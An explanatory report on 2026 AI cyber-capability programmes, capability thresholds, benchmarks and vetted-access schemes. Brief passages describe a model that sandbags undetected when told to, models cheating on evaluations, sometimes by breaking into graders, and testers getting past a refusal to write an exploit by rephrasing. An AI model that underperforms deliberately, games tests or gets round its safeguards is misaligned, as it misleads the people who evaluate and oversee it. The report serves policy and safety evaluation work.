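The 271 bugs were not ready-made attacks either. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to see whether an attacker could use a bug. It assumes that certain kinds of memory error could be exploited with enough effort, which leaves more time for finding and fixing others. Some attempts to escape the sandbox also failed. The logs contained many attempts at a technique that human researchers had used in earlier years, but a change Mozilla had since made to the browser's design blocked them all.

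Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* adds that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs. The model could do this work far faster and in many places at once. Mozilla expects this to favour defenders eventually, because a program has a finite number of flaws and an attacker gains less from spending months on one bug if the maintainers can find it with little effort.

Cloudflare had a harder sorting problem because it ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Its harness ran about fifty agents at a time, each looking for one type of attack in one small area. A separate agent with different instructions then tried to disprove every finding. For a flaw in code that several programs shared, further agents traced whether outside data could reach it, which an attacker would also want to know. Cloudflare considers this tracing the most important stage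 because a flaw that no outsider can reach is much less urgent.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs with an AI model, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers would have. The model did less well at writing patches, a few of which fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else that depended on the code. To find a flaw, a model needs to understand one way a program can fail. To repair the flaw well, it must also know everything the program has to keep doing, which an attacker doesn't need to know.

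Cloudflare was one of roughly fifty organisations in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. After about a month, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. It gave a fuller breakdown for its separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The figures below are from 22 May 2026.

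| Open-source findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities the model reported, of any severity | 23,019 |
| Vulnerabilities the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical reports that reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked reports that described a real vulnerability | 1,587 |
| Checked reports confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did the rest. About nine in ten of the checked reports described real vulnerabilities, a far higher rate than maintainers had come to expect from AI. The model was less reliable about severity. In more than a third of the checked reports, the vulnerability either did not exist or was less serious than the model had rated it. Anthropic projects that the scan will yield nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical vulnerabilities. That projection holds only if the unchecked reports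 are as accurate as the checked ones.

Repairs lagged far behind reports. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic may have missed patches released without public notice. But some maintainers, often volunteers, asked it to slow down because they had no time to write more patches. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic scanning tool used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

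OpenAI's Linux system went further than these efforts by generating a patch for each of the 948 flaws it had exploited. Human researchers reviewed the findings before sending vulnerabilities and proposed fixes to the kernel's maintainers, according to Slashdot. Each exploit gave the maintainers strong evidence that the flaw was serious, but an attacker with the same exploit could have used it to take over a machine before the patch reached users.

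### Whether the abilities can be separated

Moussouris warns that any fix to the model would make it worse at repairing software, which implies that repairing code and finding vulnerabilities cannot be separated, at least for ordinary repair. Defenders need to ask a model to fix the bugs in a file, explain why each fix matters and write tests that confirm it. In her piece for Luta Security, she calls this "find, fix, and test loop" the most valuable thing AI can do for defence.

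The `set_name` example supports her. To add the length check, a model has to recognize why `strcpy` is dangerous there, and to test the check, it has to come up with a sixteen-character name. A developer who removed the abilities that help an attacker would therefore also remove the model's ability to make this repair.

Anthropic's classifiers instead sort requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones. Looking for vulnerabilities is ambiguous, because it clearly concerns security but may well be defensive, whereas building a chain of exploits is harmful. For Fable 5, Anthropic blocked ambiguous and harmful requests, along with many that were probably benign, so that it would miss fewer harmful ones.

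These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Moussouris is describing what a model can do and Anthropic is describing which requests it should answer. Her argument also covers only the early stages, up to a test that triggers the flaw. It doesn't establish that maintainers need a model that can chain four exploits together. Mozilla's practice suggests that many don't, since Mozilla fixes memory errors without first proving that anyone could exploit them.

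Benign and ambiguous requests are hard to tell apart. "Fix this function" sounds like everyday programming and "find the vulnerability in this function" like security research, yet the answers may contain the same information. To catch the first request, a filter has to judge the answer as well as the wording, and it will then block a good deal of ordinary work. The new classifier Anthropic trained after the June order blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted roughly this drawback, though here it came from a filter in front of the model, which left the model's own ability unchanged.

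It is easier to justify a limit that separates finding vulnerabilities from building exploits, and OpenAI has set one near that point. Its Daybreak programme has a tier for most defenders, called Blue, which covers finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code and checking patches. Another tier, Red, covers checking whether an exploit works and includes OpenAI's specialised security models. Even this limit can make defenders' work harder. Cloudflare found that a report with a working demonstration took much less time to judge, and a maintainer with 500 reports and no demonstrations may fix the wrong ones first.

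Training a model to refuse doesn't separate the abilities either, because the model still has the ability when it refuses. The version of Mythos Preview that Cloudflare used lacked the extra safeguards of public models, but it still declined some requests. In one case it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs, then refused to write a demonstration exploit. When Cloudflare's team rephrased the request, they got a different answer.

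A developer could try to remove the ability itself by filtering out training data that teaches the unwanted skill, or by unlearning, which means training a finished model further until it does badly at chosen tasks. Both methods seem more feasible for specialised facts than for a general skill. Much of what teaches a model to find flaws is ordinary programming material, such as bug reports, code reviews and old patches. The same material teaches it to repair them, so filtering it all out would leave the model poor at programming.

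A narrower filter might do better if it removed only detailed accounts of how to defeat a system's memory protections, which matter a great deal for building exploits and much less for adding a length check. This could weaken the later stages of an attack while preserving most of the model's ability to repair code. OpenAI's Linux results cast some doubt on this, however. OpenAI reports that at least ten of the techniques its system used were previously unknown, so the model could not simply have copied them from its training data. A model that can invent techniques might also reinvent some that a filter had removed, although it may have needed known techniques to develop the new ones.

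The evidence on whether the skills develop together is mixed. With each better model, Mozilla saw finding bugs, building test cases and explaining the consequences improve together, as one would expect if they rest on a shared understanding of code. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, starting from the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, specifically to get better at tasks such as developing exploit chains. Extra training can therefore raise the attacking skills beyond their usual level, though it doesn't follow that training could lower them just as selectively.

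Moussouris supports her claim with reasoning and long experience rather than an experiment. To test it directly, researchers could take two copies of one model, remove the ability to build exploits from one, and have both try to repair and exploit the same flaws. If the altered copy repaired as many flaws as the original but built far fewer working exploits, a developer could release it to the public and keep the original for vetted defenders. Researchers would also have to try to restore the removed ability, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it.

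## Measuring a dangerous capability and setting a threshold

As long as developers cannot remove a model's ability to attack software without damaging its ability to repair software, anyone who wants to restrict models by capability has to decide how much ability is too much. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra duties or limits begin. Lawmakers, agencies and developers have tried to set one by measuring the computation used in training, by describing the dangerous ability in words, and by specifying a score on a test.

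### Counting the computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It tends to rise with the model's ability, so a regulator can use it as a proxy for ability. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the developers of certain powerful models to report to the federal government. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on how laws can single out the most advanced models, explains that the order told the Department of Commerce to write detailed criteria and set an interim rule until it did. That rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

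The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", which puts the model in a class with extra duties. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as part of this class based on other evidence, such as its benchmark results or number of users.

Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, but a developer can estimate the computation needed to train it before training starts. The developer therefore knows early whether the rules will apply, and a regulator can check the figure later.

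The drawback is that computation is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If they halved the requirement every year, a model that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take only 2 × 10^25 in 2027. It would fall well below the old American threshold but be just as good at hacking into a bank.

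California's legislators tried to deal with this in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. One version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped the second category and required that training also cost more than $100 million. The change made the bill less likely to burden small developers but more likely to miss a capable model that was cheap to train.

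The amount of computation used in training also does not indicate what a model is good at. Two models trained with the same number of operations fall on the same side of the threshold, even if one learned mostly from source code and the other mostly from novels.

### Describing the danger

Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was also concerned with "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as large, general models trained on broad data that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of its examples was a model that enabled powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in many kinds of target.

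A model met the definition even if its developer gave users only a version with safeguards. It also met the definition if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. The definition therefore tested only capability, and a better filter could not have taken a model out of the class, even if it reduced the danger. One practical reason for such a rule is that anyone who steals or downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

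A definition in words is flexible but vague. The order did not specify how high a "high level of performance" had to be or how much work counted as an easy modification. In comments on a NIST draft about these models, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argued that the term "dual use" is nearly meaningless as a basis for regulation because virtually any tool has both good and bad uses. That is a fair criticism of the label, but less so of the definition, which also required strong performance at seriously risky tasks. For example, someone can use a word processor to write a ransom note, but a word processor does not meet the definition. ICLE's complaint is stronger against another of the order's examples, a model that evades human oversight through "deception or obfuscation". ICLE thought this could describe much ordinary software, including encryption.

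OpenAI's description is narrower. Its Preparedness Framework, a company policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, rates a model Critical if it can do either of two things. One is to find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. The other is to devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. A hardened system has strong defences, such as an up-to-date browser with a sandbox.

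A model could therefore be Critical because it is very good at writing exploits, even if it cannot run a campaign against a company. These conditions are concrete enough for a team of experts to test, but the experts would still have to use judgement, because OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many" or which defences make a system hardened.

### Requiring a score

A test score is more exact than a description, provided the test measures the right thing. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop the classified cyber tests and the threshold that determine which models count as covered frontier models.

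The secrecy prevents developers from training a model on the questions. But it also means a developer cannot work out by itself whether its model will pass the threshold, and one use of the order's voluntary review process is to find out. Outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible or whether the government applies it equally to every company.

Developers also use descriptions and scores together. OpenAI's description of Critical doesn't specify a test score, so the company had to decide what its test results showed about Astra.

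### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. It tightened security at once, before it had settled on a rating for Astra, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical, and it released the model two days later.

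Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, but no working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the scoring. Sixteen milestones run from reaching the faulty code to "arbitrary code execution", meaning that the attacker can make the program run any commands. The model gets five attempts at each vulnerability. If any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution, the model gets full marks. Otherwise, its mark is the number of different milestones it reached, divided by sixteen. The final score is the average of the 41 marks.

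Partial credit makes the score easy to misread. A model that built complete exploits for 20 of 41 vulnerabilities and reached eight of 16 milestones on each of the other 21 would score (20 + 21 × 8/16) / 41, or about 74%, although it had fully exploited fewer than half.

Astra scored 100% on the benchmark, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the benchmark as saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish Astra from a more capable model. OpenAI also suspected contamination, the leaking of material about the test into Astra's training data. People had publicly discussed some of the vulnerabilities used in the test for years. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended vulnerability, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used it to take control.

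OpenAI therefore built a replacement set of 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 11.5%, according to a table from OpenAI that the security vendor Penligent reproduces. The results below compare the two models on this test and three others.

| Test | What the model had to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
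|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 older V8 vulnerabilities | 100% | 78.5% |
| Newer V8 set | Exploit 20 V8 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Build complete exploits for 869 known vulnerabilities | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through 22 pieces of software similar to OpenAI's own | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| FrontierCyber | Meet 226 attack goals on real software and hardware | 38.1% | 15.0% |

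Both models did much worse on the newer V8 set, but contamination may not be the only reason, because the newer vulnerabilities could also be harder. OpenAI also describes those results as rates of arbitrary code execution, and if the scores give no credit for partial progress, stricter marking explains some of the drop. Astra's lead over Sol remains despite these uncertainties. While attempting the newer set, Astra also found and used two zero-days that it could not have memorised from public reports.

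The trials that came closest to OpenAI's description of Critical used real targets. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a hardened browser and some common research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts monitored safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working chain of exploits. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The finished chain escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. In a second trial, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

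Outside testing by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, gave slightly different results. In its FrontierCyber evaluation, a model must attack real products that contain no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category, Elite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most Medium and Hard challenges also remained unsolved. Astra's success rate was 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, so the labels may not match how difficult the challenges are for a model.

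These results do not necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because the two teams may have used different targets, time limits and definitions of "fully hardened". But OpenAI describes only two expert trials in detail, and a stricter reading of "many hardened real-world critical systems" could have required more. The company wrote the definition, ran most of the tests and made the decision. It had a commercial reason to avoid a rating that brought delays, although the same rating is also publicity for the model's power.

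### Attacks on simulated networks

An exploit for one browser is only part of an attack on an organisation. To test the rest, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers with vulnerabilities that a model can attack in sequence. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* introduced two ranges: one for a 32-step attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones", and one for a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

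The corporate range has about twenty computers in four connected sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to work its way through on its own. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the corporate range in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete the industrial range, called "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026, updated in August), four publicly released closed models had completed the corporate range by July, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it once in ten attempts.

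A low success rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A threshold based on a success rate therefore needs to specify how many attempts the model gets.

The ranges are easier than a well-run company's network in other ways. Nobody is defending them, they have no defensive software, and setting off an alarm does not count against a model. AISI also built a route through each one, whereas a real network may not have any. A model that completes "The Last Ones" has shown that it can attack a small, weakly defended business once it is inside. That falls short of OpenAI's description of Critical, which requires hardened targets, but many real businesses are small and weakly defended.

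### Absolute capability and marginal uplift

So far, each threshold applies to what a model can do, regardless of what other tools are available. Marginal uplift is how much the model adds to what a user could already do with those tools.

A rule that restricts every model scoring above 50% on a set of hacking tasks ignores what attackers can already do with open-weight models. Suppose a new model scores 60%. If the best open-weight model scores 55%, an attacker with access to the new model can do five more tasks in every hundred, and restricting it takes a useful tool away from defenders while leaving attackers with one nearly as good. If the best open-weight model scores only 10%, the attacker can do fifty more, and the restriction denies attackers a tool they could not easily replace.

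ICLE prefers a marginal approach, and cites a framework that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, wrote for open-weight models. Under that framework, a risk counts only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, other AI models and older technology, and goes beyond what models already released have made possible. The agency conceded that risks meeting all these conditions are hard to assess on current evidence.

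A regulator that looks only at marginal uplift can also miss a large cumulative increase in capability, which an absolute threshold would catch. Suppose the best open-weight model succeeds on 10% of the tasks, and ten releases follow, each five points better than the last. Anyone can then download a model that succeeds on 60%, but the regulator might never have restricted any of the releases, because each added only five points.

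An average also may not show which tasks changed. Completing five more tasks in a hundred matters little if they are slight variations on the others, but a great deal if they include the only attack that works on hospital networks. Uplift depends on the user too, since a model may help an expert do a task faster but enable a beginner to do it at all.

In tests, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the corporate range on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. On ExploitBench it scored 32% but never achieved arbitrary code execution, which the best models did for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. In July 2026, the leading closed models could still do much that the open-weight ones could not. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. An ordinary attacker using the public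 versions of the closed models would probably have gained less than the scores imply.

The choice of test also affects the gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on short tasks GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, but on long attacks it only matched one released nearly seven months earlier. The executive order of June 2026 bases its threshold on a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and does not mention uplift, although officials could still compare models within the classified process.

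### When a score misses the danger

A high score on a sound test proves that a model has the capability being tested. But a dangerous model can score below a threshold if elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out its best performance, is weak.

The amount of computation a model gets during the test is one example. Testers measure it in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could complete "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do it. A low token limit underestimates models most on long tasks, since a model generally needs more tokens for work that takes a person longer.

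AISI also calculates a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizon of the leading models was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If a law restricted models with a horizon above eight hours, these models would be restricted if tested with the larger budget but not with the smaller one. Attackers may well be able to use more than 50 million tokens, since AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run with some leading closed models cost about $85.

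Refusals can also lower a score. On a biology test that OpenAI built with specialists, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%, but it declined to answer many of the others. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure probably lies between the two, and OpenAI treats the higher one as a cautious upper limit. A developer can also test a version of the model without refusal training, as OpenAI did for some of its most sensitive biology tests.

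Even a thorough test measures only the model and tools used in it. A developer may later connect the model to better software, let it run for longer, or train it further. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound for this reason. The version of Mythos Preview that finished both of AISI's ranges was newer than one AISI had already tested, and Mozilla's engineers used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more flaws after they built a better harness. A regulator that tests a model once, before release, will miss such gains.

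A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do worse, in which case its score will understate its ability. OpenAI found that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without monitors detecting it, but this does not show that it would do so unprompted. An understated score matters less for a model that a developer has already rated Critical than for one that appears to fall just short of that rating.

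Cheating tends to inflate scores. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. ExploitGym uses a second AI agent to check that a model exploited the intended vulnerability instead of taking a shortcut. But a score obtained by cheating can't always be dismissed, because a model that gets the answer by breaking into the grading system has failed the exercise but shown that it can break into systems.

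### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt shared limits, with perplexity as a common metric, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Measuring perplexity requires no hacking tests. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

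Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower perplexity means better prediction. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

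Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it improves when developers find more efficient methods as well as when they use more computers. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made this point. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, considered perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general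 capability. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149, although GPT-4.5 had the lower, and so better, loss (0.876 against 0.902).

Pretraining loss has a serious flaw as a measure of hacking skill in particular, because it doesn't reflect skills added by later training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, is GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training in attack skills. If both models share the same pretraining, they have the same pretraining loss, and a limit based on it would not distinguish between them.

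Kaplan also objects that companies could change their measured loss by adjusting the training data or the way they run the test. Each company currently measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not the numbers. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements, so the two disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss. Kaplan wants companies to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

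## Staged release and access for vetted users

A developer that considers a model too dangerous to release to everyone at once can still give some people access. In a staged release, the developer makes the model available to successively wider groups. With vetted access, it checks people's identity and purpose and admits only those who pass. Vetting is meant to keep criminals out permanently, whereas in a staged release they can get the model by waiting for the last stage. Developers often combine the two by letting vetted users in first.

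In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In the schemes of 2026, the companies keep the weights on their own servers, so they can also take access away again.

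### Anthropic's invitation list and what replaced it

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give organisations it had chosen access to its Mythos Preview model. It named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, and wanted better safeguards before releasing other models of that class.

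Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on 2 June, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to be an important potential target and meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration early access, but it favours organisations with a great many users.

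A week later, Anthropic offered members the newer Mythos 5, while the public got Fable 5, which has filters that block much security work. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered a single level of access and covered only less capable models. Anyone with a paid account can apply, and Anthropic said it would move Glasswing's members into the top level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three current levels.

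| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Studying malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
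| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. It must also declare that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the credentials programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days.

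Red Team Access is for groups that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They need background checks on staff, devices the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network connections. They also need evidence of their work. An established testing firm can show public credit for finding a recent vulnerability, for example, while a company's own team can show security certifications or a redacted test report. Applicants for Specialized Access must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access, and the US government takes part in every review.

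Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data at every access level, and it keeps its biology safeguards on at every level. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety. Some customers are exempt from this retention. Automated systems flag suspicious use, and people review the flags.

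Mythos 5.2, the current version, is still restricted to vetted users, but the group that can apply has grown a great deal. An independent researcher can now request a more advanced model than the one about fifty organisations had in April.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI originally set out three levels of access to GPT-5.5 under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. Ordinary users got the model with standard safeguards, approved defenders got it with fewer refusals, and a smaller group could use a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had earlier restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April. Shortly before that, it had criticised Anthropic for limiting access to Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted in AppSec Santa (2026).

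On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the approved access levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. To measure what each level allows, OpenAI gave its models requests for advanced attack work, such as developing chains of exploits and getting around login checks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue switches off the filters around Sol, but Sol itself still refuses most such requests, while OpenAI trained the Cyber model to accept more of them. The test shows that the important boundary for building attacks lies between Blue and Red, but it doesn't show that Blue is useless, because it leaves out the everyday defensive work that Blue is meant for.

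Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, they must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and log in with a physical security key, a small device that a thief cannot copy over the internet. Organisations describe their security work and the account they will use. After approval, an administrator has to turn the extra help on for chosen employees or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, users also have to switch it on before making a request. OpenAI monitors use and forbids customers to resell access or build it into products for outsiders without separate approval.

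The current rules, as OpenAI lists them, differ from model to model.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards for most users | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
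| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber functions from the first testers to defenders with Blue access, but has only partly done so. Astra refuses fewer requests from Blue users whose organisations also have Red approval, while other Blue users still have the standard safeguards. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval. Defenders with only Blue access therefore get less and less help from OpenAI's strongest models, even though the terms of Blue access have hardly changed.

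### Google and Gemini 4 Argon

In July 2026 Google restricted a specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published neither its selection criteria nor a date for general release.

Google made its scheme more formal on 2 September with the Fairwind Program. According to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), the program starts with governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms, and has more than 650 participants. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the company checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Members may give access only to their own security teams and must track how employees use it.

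On 30 September, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable general model, from the public and gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. It also gave the US government early access. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google would next give access to subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough, according to Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*.

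Google released Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, after a restricted stage of thirteen days (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). This was mainly a staged release, because vetting determined only who could use Argon first. But Google's specialised cyber models are still available only to approved members of Fairwind.

### How much a head start is worth

All three companies justify these limits by saying they give defenders a head start. Two Google security leaders quoted by Quartz (2026) said restricting the July model would let defenders find and fix critical flaws before anyone exploited them.

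Suppose that widely used software contains 1,000 flaws that a new model can find, and that only vetted defenders can use the model at first. If they repair 150 flaws a month and attackers get an equally good model after five months, 250 flaws will still be open by then. But if the restriction keeps out so many defenders that the rest repair only 50 a month, 750 will still be open.

If the developer had released the model to everyone on the first day, attackers would have had it while all 1,000 flaws were open. Even the slow version of the restriction is better than that, but it gives up most of the possible benefit. A developer that wants to give defenders a head start therefore has a strong reason to admit good ones quickly.

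The example leaves out several things. Programmers keep adding flaws, and if they added 100 a month, even the faster defenders would end up with 750 open. It also counts a flaw as closed once someone writes a patch, although many machines will not have installed it. Some flaws matter far more than others, and attackers can find some flaws without the new model.

The repair rate may not depend much on access either. By May, maintainers were already struggling to keep up with Anthropic's reports. If they remain overwhelmed, giving the model to another thousand researchers may mostly add to the backlog of reports. The restriction would then hinder defenders less than the example suggests, but the head start would also help them less, because they could not make full use of it.

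Nobody knows in advance how long the head start will last. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. By July, three months after Glasswing began, four publicly released closed models could complete the same simulated corporate attack as Mythos Preview when testers switched off their system-level safeguards. Only those safeguards kept some attackers from getting comparable help.

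### Leaks and identity checks

The defenders' head start ends early if an attacker also gains access to the model. If that happened after one month in the example, 850 flaws would still be unfixed. At least a few unauthorised parties got access to Mythos, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai daybreak security ai*, which appears to copy a report from The Verge. Each organisation a developer admits adds employees and contractors whose accounts someone could steal.

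The developer can close a stolen account, but by then the thief may have obtained enough flaws and exploits for a major attack.

The developers have responded mainly with rules about accounts. From 15 December, Anthropic will require even Defense Access users to use phishing-resistant login, and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its limit on Red Team or Specialized users loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from organisations whose network addresses are on an approved list.

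These rules are better at stopping people who steal access than at stopping dishonest users who have been approved. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have the required controls, so it relies partly on their word. A passport can confirm an applicant's identity but cannot show what they will do with an exploit, and a careful criminal may have a clean record.

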